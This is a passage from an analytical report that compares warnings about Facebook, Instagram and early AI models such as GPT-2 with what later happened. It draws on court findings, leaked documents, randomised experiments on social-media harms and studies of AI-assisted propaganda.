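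Formal reviews over the same period did not catch the problem. Under a settlement that became final in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to have an independent assessor examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, concluded that in the two years to February 2017 Facebook's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' privacy was protected, although the Guardian had reported in December 2015 on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. PwC was testing whether the controls worked as Facebook had described them, while Parakilas had asked what a dishonest developer could do with the data after obtaining it.

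In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion. The company paid another $100 million to settle a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The regulator alleged that Facebook had told investors that developers might misuse data when it already knew that one had. A scorer who looked only at the wording and the outcome would count that statement as a correct prediction.

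In September 2026, in a case about Facebook's promises on data, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions, including about its investigation of app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports the judge's finding that Facebook kept making promises after its own employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. Facebook had also promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but did so for only two apps out of thousands.

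Meta calls the case a tax on speech and plans to appeal. Its lawyers argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed. Legal experts think Meta has a strong chance of reducing the penalty (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

According to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), the jury counted almost 44 million violations, about 20 times the state's population, because the count reflects how many people were expected to see each statement. The penalty therefore does not measure how much harm Parakilas foresaw.

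### Hate speech in Myanmar

Outsiders began to warn Facebook about hate speech in Myanmar in 2013, when few people there were online. According to a Reuters investigation published in August 2018, the film-maker Aela Callan met a Facebook vice-president in November 2013 to discuss the problem. Aid workers and researchers raised it again over the next two years. In May 2015 David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Yangon, told employees at Facebook's headquarters that the platform risked playing the role that radio had played in the 1994 Rwandan genocide, when broadcasters urged listeners to kill.

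Madden was partly extrapolating from the July 2014 riots in the city of Mandalay, in which two people died. The riots followed a false accusation of rape that spread on Facebook.

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. UN investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. They did not establish how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook.

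Madden's warning correctly predicted the country, the mechanism and the kind of harm. He gave no probability or date, and he did not estimate how many Burmese speakers Facebook would need to review posts. That estimate might have been more useful to a manager than the comparison with Rwanda. Reuters found that the company had only two such reviewers in early 2015. By 2018, about 18 million people in Myanmar used Facebook.

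The formal assessment of Facebook's effects on human rights in Myanmar came after the violence there. Facebook commissioned it from BSR, a non-profit consultancy on responsible business, and published the report in November 2018. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

BSR's report can't count as a forecast of the 2017 killings, but in it BSR said it expected the 2020 election to be a flashpoint and urged Facebook to prepare. Facebook hired more Burmese-speaking reviewers and removed accounts linked to the army. The election was fairly calm, but the army then alleged fraud and seized power in February 2021. Someone scoring the warning could count it as correct because of the coup, or as self-defeating because Facebook's preparations may have kept the campaign calm.

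Madden was right, but campaigners in many other countries also feared that online hatred would lead to violence, so this case doesn't show that such warnings are usually right.

### The 2018 change to the news feed

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. He predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook but that the time would be more valuable. The second prediction was too vague to test.

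The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that Facebook's ranking formula gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare, and up to 30 for a substantial comment. Its report drew on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who copied thousands of pages before she left. A formula like this doesn't distinguish friendly conversations from angry ones. If each long comment earns the full 30 points, a political insult with four long comments and no likes scores 120, while a family photograph with two long comments and 40 likes scores 100.

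In 2017 Facebook began to weight emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as heavily as a like. The Washington Post found an internal exchange in which a staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The staff member had described the mechanism correctly, but the colleague's reply gave no indication of how likely the harm was.

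Most of the other documents about the change record findings made after it. Researchers at Facebook wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative messages because they performed better. Staff of one Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. The parties' accounts are weaker evidence than the data scientists' analysis, because politicians may like to blame an algorithm for their own tone.

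Facebook acted on some of the findings, but slowly. In 2020 it stopped using predicted reshares to boost posts about politics and health. According to the documents, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce interactions. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before. If so, the weight Facebook had given the reaction for three years had exposed users to more of this content and done little to increase their activity.

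Facebook replied that one change to a ranking formula was not the source of the world's divisions, and that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. This fairly answers the claim that the change caused polarisation, but the staff member had made a narrower prediction, which the company's own data scientists supported.

### Instagram and teenagers

In the most famous Instagram document, a 2019 slide, researchers told colleagues that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Instagram had been running for nine years by then, and the finding came from a survey of how the app made its users feel, so it was not a forecast.

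Meta objected that the figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, teenage girls who struggled with the issue were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse. Both points affect how large the problem appears. If a third of teenage girls had body image problems and a third of those felt that Instagram made the problems worse, that would be one in nine teenage girls overall. The survey also relied on the girls' own judgments of what caused their feelings, which people often judge badly.

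The warnings about cosmetic-surgery filters were closer to a forecast. These filters show people their own faces with fuller lips or a thinner nose. Instagram suspended them in October 2019, after public criticism, and staff then debated whether to make the ban permanent. According to complaints that US states later filed, outside experts and several executives favoured a ban because they expected the filters to harm the mental health of young users, especially girls. Zuckerberg decided against it in April 2020, citing demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice-president for product design, wrote that she would support his decision but thought it was wrong given the risks.

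Zuckerberg's request for data was reasonable, but he treated the lack of it as a reason to go ahead. The company could have offered the filters to a random sample of adults and compared their body image with that of other users. Without a test, the decision depended on whether the filters' critics or defenders had to prove their case. Meta kept a narrower ban on filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

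Nobody can tell whether the experts were right about the filters. Teenagers who use them also see edited photographs and advertisements, so any change in their body image after April 2020 could have many causes. In the other three cases, the critics' fears at least partly came true.

### The trials of 2026

Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments have sued social media companies over harm to young people. In the first trial in Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta has appealed.

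Most of the later cases have ended in settlements, so no court will decide in those cases what the companies' staff foresaw. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children, which ended a trial in Oakland and settled claims by nearly every state, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). Two teenagers whose case was due to be the second Los Angeles trial settled with all four companies they had sued. Snap settled last, on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

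A separate New Mexico case about child safety produced the most detailed findings. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August a judge ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance. Hendricks reports that this ruling added $567 million.

New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) draws on several internal Meta documents. Witnesses described a 2018 report in which staff called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". In a May 2020 presentation, researchers drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 company studies to conclude that teenagers were very vulnerable to novelty and reward. One graphic linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. By August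 2022, staff estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

Other documents concerned sexual exploitation. In June 2019 staff tested Instagram's recommendations and found that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex, were teenagers. This would show that the algorithm favoured groomers only if teenagers made up a smaller share of the accounts it recommended to ordinary adults. In a chat in October 2020, an employee attributed 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules to the "people you may know" feature. This gave managers a clear place to start, whether or not the algorithm favoured groomers.

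All these documents date from well after Instagram's launch in 2010. They show that Meta knew about a problem, as the state had to prove, but not that anyone predicted it. Still, a finding about one product can serve as a forecast for the next. Staff had called endless scrolling addictive-like two years before Instagram launched Reels, an endless feed of short videos, in August 2020.

The verdicts don't show how accurate the forecasts were either, because the jury's count depended on what Meta disclosed. The judge told the jury to count the people under 18 who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had been.

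In the August ruling, the court also concluded that more anxiety, depression and lost sleep among teenagers were the "highly probable result" of Meta's methods for holding attention. It reached this view in 2026, after hearing weeks of evidence about teenagers' declining mental health. None of the internal documents it quotes includes a probability. People, including judges, tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it.

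Meta's experts replied that studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The court preferred the state's experts, who had considered a wider range of evidence. Randomised experiments are better evidence on that question than a court case.

### Forecasts, findings and numbers

Sorting the documents by date shows how few of the famous ones were forecasts.

| Who and when | What they wrote or said | Timing | Figure given |
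|---|---|---|---|
| Parakilas, 2012 | Developers could misuse data out of Facebook's sight | Before the quiz collected the data | None |
| Madden, 2015 | Facebook could help to incite mass violence in Myanmar | Before the 2017 killings | None |
| Facebook staff member, about 2017 | Favouring controversial posts could bring more abuse and clickbait | Around the time of the change | None |
| Stewart, 2020 | Allowing cosmetic-surgery filters was wrong given the risks | Before the filters returned | None |
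| Instagram researchers, 2019 | The app made body image issues worse for some girls | Nine years after launch | One in three |
| Instagram staff, June 2019 | The app recommended teenagers to groomers | Nine years after launch | 26% |

In this small set, all the figures come from studies of existing products. The forecasters could use a product's design or one early incident to work out how a harm would arise, but they had no count of similar cases from which to estimate how likely it was or how many people it would affect. A manager who heard "this could go wrong" from one team and "this will raise engagement by 2%" from another had no easy way to compare them.

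Staff could quantify their predictions when they had suitable data. In early 2019 Facebook was planning to encrypt private messages so that only the sender and recipient could read them. A staff briefing estimated that encryption would have cut the company's reports of child sexual abuse images the previous year by 65%, from 18.4 million to 6.4 million. These reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. Reuters found the estimate in filings from the New Mexico case in February 2026.

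This forecast was about lost evidence, not additional abuse, but a manager could use it and an auditor could check it. Meta began to encrypt Messenger by default in December 2023. The center received 36.2 million reports from all companies in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The drop matches the forecast's direction, but the raw totals exaggerate it because the center had also started to let companies combine related reports.

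The clearest forecast made just before a launch came from Twitter's safety staff. In November 2022 the company's new owner, Elon Musk, was about to let anyone buy the blue tick that had marked accounts as genuine. According to the newsletter Platformer, the staff had written a seven-page document that gave top priority to the risk of people impersonating world leaders, brands and election officials. Twitter started selling the ticks on 9 November. The next day, somebody with a blue tick posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Twitter suspended sales on 11 November. The staff gave no probability here either, but they ranked the risks, and the impersonation they had warned about happened within days instead of years.

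### False alarms and launches that changed

Haugen and the plaintiffs' lawyers selected the warnings that the public has seen. Haugen copied documents mostly from teams that studied harm. In the lawsuits, the companies had to hand over large numbers of documents, and the lawyers picked those that suggested the companies knew about the harm. The lawyers had no reason to show a jury a memo about a disaster that never happened. The defence could use such memos to show that staff often worried needlessly, but it would then have to explain why the company kept ignoring its staff.

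A few failed predictions are known. When Facebook introduced the news feed in September 2006, hundreds of thousands of users joined a protest group, and many complained that the feed would make stalking easy. The company added privacy controls within days, and most of the critics kept using the site, so the fear that people would reject the feed was wrong. Nobody measured whether the feed increased stalking, and the new controls may have prevented some of it.

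In another example from Haugen's documents, Instagram's staff thought that public like counts encouraged teenagers to compare themselves with others, and expected that hiding the counts would help. When they tested this, overall measures of wellbeing didn't change. In 2021, Instagram let users choose whether to hide the counts. The staff's theory was as plausible as the one about the angry reaction, and without the test it would probably look like another ignored warning.

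Lawsuits tend not to reveal warnings that stopped a launch, because there is no harm to sue over. Court records therefore make the people who warned about products look more powerless than they were. In 2018 Google decided not to sell a general face recognition service until it had worked through the risks. After BSR had assessed the effects on human rights, Google released a version that recognised only celebrities and let them opt out. Meta says that objections its executives raised to encryption in 2019 led it to build more safety features before the launch. In September 2021 it also paused work on an Instagram for children under 13, though that followed public outrage at Haugen's documents more than any internal review.

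These examples show that companies did what some people with concerns wanted, but they are too few, and too flattering to the companies, to show how often a review changes a product. In the four main cases, the people who gave the warnings had no power to block a decision. Parakilas and Stewart could only advise executives who were also responsible for growth, and Madden was a visitor.

### Meta's automated risk review

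By then Meta had built a much larger system for reviewing changes before launch. The FTC's 2019 settlement required it to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, and it had human reviewers for other risks too. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, a product team needed approval from reviewers before it could release a change. Under the new system, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision that lists the risks and the conditions it has to meet, then confirms that it has met them.

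Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that experts would still examine novel or complex issues, and that it would audit the automated decisions. But according to the documents, the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas, such as risks to young people and AI safety. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk department and told staff that automation had reduced the need for those jobs.

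The case for the change is reasonable. Reviewers who have to approve every new button have less time for an encryption plan, and two reviewers may treat the same proposal differently. But the system has to classify a proposal as low-risk before anyone has looked at it closely, and an adjustment to the weight of an emoji could easily have passed as routine in 2017. The questionnaire also relies on answers from the people who want to launch the product, and it may miss new kinds of harm, as data protection checklists may.

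Meta could use its automated risk reviews to produce better evidence about forecasts. If the system recorded the risks it predicted for every change, including the thousands that turn out to be harmless, the records would include the false alarms that leaks and lawsuits leave out. An outside researcher with access to those records could calculate how often the warnings came true and whether the remaining human reviewers were more accurate.

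## Experiments on whether social media caused the predicted harms

A warning about a product is correct only if the harm occurred and the product caused it. The internal documents and court cases do not establish that social media caused the harms, because political hostility and teenagers' mental health could have worsened for many other reasons. Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to leave a platform or see a different feed, and from comparisons of similar groups that gained access to a platform at different times.

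### Paying people to leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They first asked 2,743 users how much money they would want for doing so. About 60% would accept less than $102, and the researchers randomly assigned these people either to deactivate for that sum or to carry on as usual. Those who deactivated spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

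A much larger trial before the 2020 election found smaller effects. It covered nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University. Some users stayed off the platform for six weeks, and the control group stayed off for only the first week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the six-week Facebook group and 0.041 in the six-week Instagram group. Because both groups took the first week off, these figures measure only the effect of the five additional weeks, and the full benefit of leaving could be larger.

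The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The Instagram result fits the warnings about girls, but it is weak support because it comes from an exploratory analysis, and researchers who divide a sample in several ways will often find a group with a larger effect by chance. The participants were also adults, while most of the warnings were about teenagers.

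Participants necessarily know they have left Facebook, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to or because they thought the researchers hoped for it. The 2018 trial also left out the 40% who wanted more than $102 to leave. They could be the people Facebook helps most or those who find it hardest to stop using it.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided both problems in a 2022 paper about Facebook's first years. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread to other colleges in stages. The researchers combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a long-running survey of student health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet. If the share of students with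 symptoms of depression rose from 25% to 28% at colleges that had just got Facebook and from 25% to 26% at the others, this method would attribute two percentage points of the increase to Facebook.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which the researchers estimated was about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had harmed their academic work.

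An effect of this size is barely noticeable in one person but can matter in a large population. Suppose 10% of students need treatment for poor mental health, and every student's mental health then worsens by 0.085 standard deviations. If mental health is normally distributed, the share needing treatment rises to about 11.6%, or about 16,000 more students in every million.

Selective colleges tended to get Facebook first, so the order was not random. The method controls for lasting differences between colleges, but not for events that happened to affect the early colleges just as Facebook arrived. Facebook in 2004 also had no news feed or phone app. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm college students' mental health, but much weaker evidence about how much harm today's platforms do to 14-year-olds.

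### How large is the harm to teenagers?

Researchers disagree sharply about whether social media harms teenagers, partly because most of the data show only correlations. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had found in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. Haidt and Jean Twenge objected that this figure combined social media with television, and girls with boys. They put the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at about 0.2.

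Some of this dispute is about how to describe the size of a correlation. A correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of the variation, which sounds negligible. But if half of all girls were heavy users, and girls were divided equally into those with better and worse mental health, the same correlation would mean that 60% of heavy users were in the worse half, compared with 40% of light users. That would be a serious problem if social media caused the whole gap.

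It is harder to determine how much of the gap social media caused. Unhappy girls may turn to social media, and a third factor such as bullying at school could increase both their distress and their use. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research that links a later start to better mental health. But parents who make their children wait may differ from other parents in many ways.

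Trials could settle the question, but few have included anyone under 18. A 2025 review by Laura Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten trials in which people, mostly young adults, gave up social media for a short time. It found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. But the trials had only 4,674 participants in total, and even a single trial of that size would often miss an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. The review is therefore evidence against large average benefits, but is compatible with the small ones in the 2020 trial.

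Australia began a much bigger test on 10 December 2025, when it started requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again three months later. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing did not change. eSafety reported separately that the share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

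These results provide almost no evidence on whether social media harms children, because so few of them stopped using it. About half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, a ten-percentage-point fall in the share of children with accounts would raise average wellbeing by only 0.01 standard deviations, far too little to detect among 803 children. The study also had no comparison group, and its first survey ran into the summer holidays.

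Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and compared social media use just below and just above the age limit of 16, since teenagers on either side should otherwise be similar. They found no clear jump in use at 16, and more than 85% of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms. But they had planned the sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed one of 10 or 20 points. The main outcomes were how often and how long adolescents used social media, not how they felt. Another survey of the same group is due in December 2026.

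Before the law took effect, 44% of the children in the regulator's survey expected it to affect them badly and 19% expected it to do them good. Three months later, 20% reported bad effects, 12% reported good ones and 65% said it had made no difference. Many of the children whose fears had not come true still had their accounts, so it is too early to say those fears were unfounded. As a side effect, the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%.

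### Changing the feed

Critics also feared that feeds ranked by engagement would make people more hostile to their political opponents. In 2023, academics working with Meta published several experiments that tested this during the 2020 US election. In one, they gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months. In others, they removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds or showed them fewer posts from like-minded sources. The changes considerably altered what people saw, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or other political attitudes.

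In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues objected that the experiment had compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of Facebook's algorithm. Meta had introduced emergency measures to limit misinformation around the 2020 election, and the critics calculated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by at least 24%. Switching to a chronological feed might have looked better against Facebook's ordinary algorithm. The original team stood by its results and replied that its paper had already cautioned that a different period or algorithm might give different results. Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for late 2020, but the experiment can't show what the algorithm did in calmer months, or after the 2018 change that Facebook's own staff had worried about.

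In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had almost no effect. This difference suggests another reason why the Meta team found nothing.

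The two results are compatible if the algorithm changes whom people follow. Users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds if they switched back. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as Meta's did, could miss influence that the algorithm had already had. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may respond differently to what they read.

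The algorithm on X moved opinion in one direction without making people feel colder towards the other party. Someone scoring critics' warnings about polarisation would have to count this as a different effect, and whether it is a harm at all depends partly on the scorer's politics.

Two other teams changed feeds without a platform's cooperation, using browser extensions that rearranged posts as they loaded. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. They moved these posts down the feed for some users and added more for others. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Most of the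 rankings promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines or challenge stereotypes. Both teams asked participants to rate their feelings towards the parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants and length | Hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Chronological instead of ranked | Over 20,000 on each platform, three months | No detectable change |
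| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 4,965, seven weeks | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 727, one week | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 529, one week | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386, up to six months | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

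The experiments that reduced hostility targeted particular kinds of posts, while switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may offset one another. Meta's chronological feed contained less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

The effects of targeted changes are small and imprecise. Showing people fewer hostile posts could plausibly have changed their feelings by anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants in one half of that experiment saw 91% fewer hostile posts and those in the other half saw only 23% more, yet feelings changed by about the same amount in both. Added posts may be more noticeable than missing ones, or chance may have made one of the estimates too large. In the longer experiment, the overall index of hostility fell by just 0.03 standard deviations, and wellbeing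 didn't change.

Leaving a platform altogether has had mixed political effects. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced both political polarisation and people's knowledge of the news. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* reports that people who left in the larger 2020 trial took less part in politics. But their feelings towards the parties and their positions on issues did not change significantly, according to PsyPost's *Did access to Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election*.

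### What these experiments cannot test

Nearly all of these experiments changed a platform for a few people and left it the same for everyone else. Such experiments cannot detect effects that occur only when the whole network changes. For example, European parties told Facebook that its ranking pushed them towards negative messages. If it did, voters in both the treatment and control groups would have been exposed to the harsher politics, on television as well as online, so comparing the groups could not reveal the effect. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because people who write posts would then have a reason to write differently.

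The effect of leaving social media on wellbeing also depends on whether others leave. A teenager who leaves Instagram alone may miss party invitations, but if the whole class leaves, the invitations will go out some other way. In the Australian survey, the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. The regulator cautions that publicity about the law could have caused this. Still, the fall suggests that trials in which individuals leave could underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving. The college study doesn't have this weakness, because Facebook reached whole campuses.

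Short experiments may also miss slow effects. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* notes that party loyalty may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers on the X experiment, said in PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* that the effects appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years. But it would be a mistake to estimate the effect over a decade by multiplying the seven-week effect, because people may adjust. Stray and colleagues think that their participants had largely finished adjusting by the end of the study.

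Even the largest trials are too small to reliably detect rare, severe harm. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be blackmailed or driven to self-harm during a trial without the product, and the product doubles that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group, many times the 35,000 in the whole 2020 trial. An average can also hide such harm, since it may improve even if a platform devastates one person while slightly cheering up 99 others.

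### Which warnings were right

The warning with the best experimental support is that social media makes its users somewhat unhappier. The payment trials and the college study used different methods, and all found a small average harm. None of them tested the stronger claim that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression. The Australian law has not yet changed children's habits enough to test it either. The warning about cosmetic-surgery filters also remains untested.

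Experiments support the mechanism behind the warnings about polarisation better than they support the predicted result. X's algorithm showed users 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than a chronological feed did. Seeing more hostile posts also made people a little more hostile. But there is no good experimental evidence that ranking by engagement was a major cause of American polarisation. It could still have been one if the damage was slow or spread through the whole network.

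Some warnings can be checked without an experiment. Investigators could trace Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, so Parakilas was right about the misuse, whether or not it changed any votes.

Researchers can't ethically run an experiment to test the warning about Myanmar, but they can compare places with different levels of Facebook use. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found in 2021 that when anti-refugee posts surged on Facebook in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used Facebook, and that local internet outages weakened this link. Their findings make it more credible that Facebook contributed to the killings in Myanmar, though attacks in German towns are very different from a campaign led by an army.

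## What AI labs predicted before release and what happened

AI labs have published warnings about their own models since 2019, so some are now old enough to compare with what happened. Five of the most prominent forecasts were about disinformation, misuse of an early text generator, jobs, emotional reliance on chatbots, and hacking. The labs usually named a harm without saying how large it would be or when it would occur, so their forecasts are harder to score than an engineer's estimate of dust or noise.

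### Disinformation

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords).

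OpenAI described these as applications it could imagine and did not predict how large any of them would be or when they would happen, so almost nothing that happened later could have proved it wrong. Its claim that technology was making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper was easier to test, but OpenAI did not say by how much.

OpenAI still acted on the warning. It held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and released a much smaller one. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Labs call this staged release. It is meant to give people time to study each version, and the lab time to watch for misuse, before the next one comes out. OpenAI also gave selected researchers early access to the larger versions.

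By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the next largest version. But propagandists need more than credible text, and the survey did not measure how much it would cost to produce text with the model or whether anyone would read it.

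Little misuse in an early stage of release is also weak evidence about later stages, because a spammer who finds the small model useless will wait for a better one. With GPT-2, though, there seems to have been little misuse in the final stage too. Anyone could download the full model a year before the 2020 US election, and the wave of AI misinformation that many people feared did not arrive. The forecast was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, and staged release can't explain why, because it had ended by then. OpenAI had said that more coherent text generators were more likely to attract misuse, so the forecast should be judged separately for later models.

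*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) examined those later models in more detail. Researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University and Stanford wrote it, drawing on a 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway an audience's opinions. They listed seven changes that might follow, including more propagandists, larger campaigns, more persuasive text and propaganda that was harder to discover. They expected changes in the "medium term" but did not say how many years that meant.

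Propagandists did use language models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns that used its models. The campaigns came from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, and none had gained much of an audience by using the models. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a more successful campaign, which OpenAI reported in October 2026. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. A researcher who studies such campaigns said the writing seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

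Some evidence also supports the prediction of more propagandists. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, reports that US officials saw a wider variety of groups running influence campaigns before the 2026 midterms, including Hezbollah and others with fewer resources, which they attributed to AI tools.

Experiments support the forecast about persuasion. In a 2024 study by Goldstein and others, about 24% of Americans who had read no article agreed with a set of propaganda claims. The share rose to 47% among those who read articles from real covert campaigns and 44% among those who read versions written by GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. A machine could therefore nearly match professional propagandists, at least with readers who were paid to read the articles.

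Nobody can tell whether the prediction that propaganda would become harder to discover was right, because nobody can count the campaigns that remain undiscovered. Operatives who use ChatGPT may avoid the copied phrases that used to expose campaigns, but they also leave a record on OpenAI's computers.

### Deepfakes and votes

It is harder to tell whether any of this changed what people believed or how they voted. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested such fears against that year's elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in elections worldwide. Half of them weren't deceptive. For example, one candidate in California had lost his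 voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to speak to voters.

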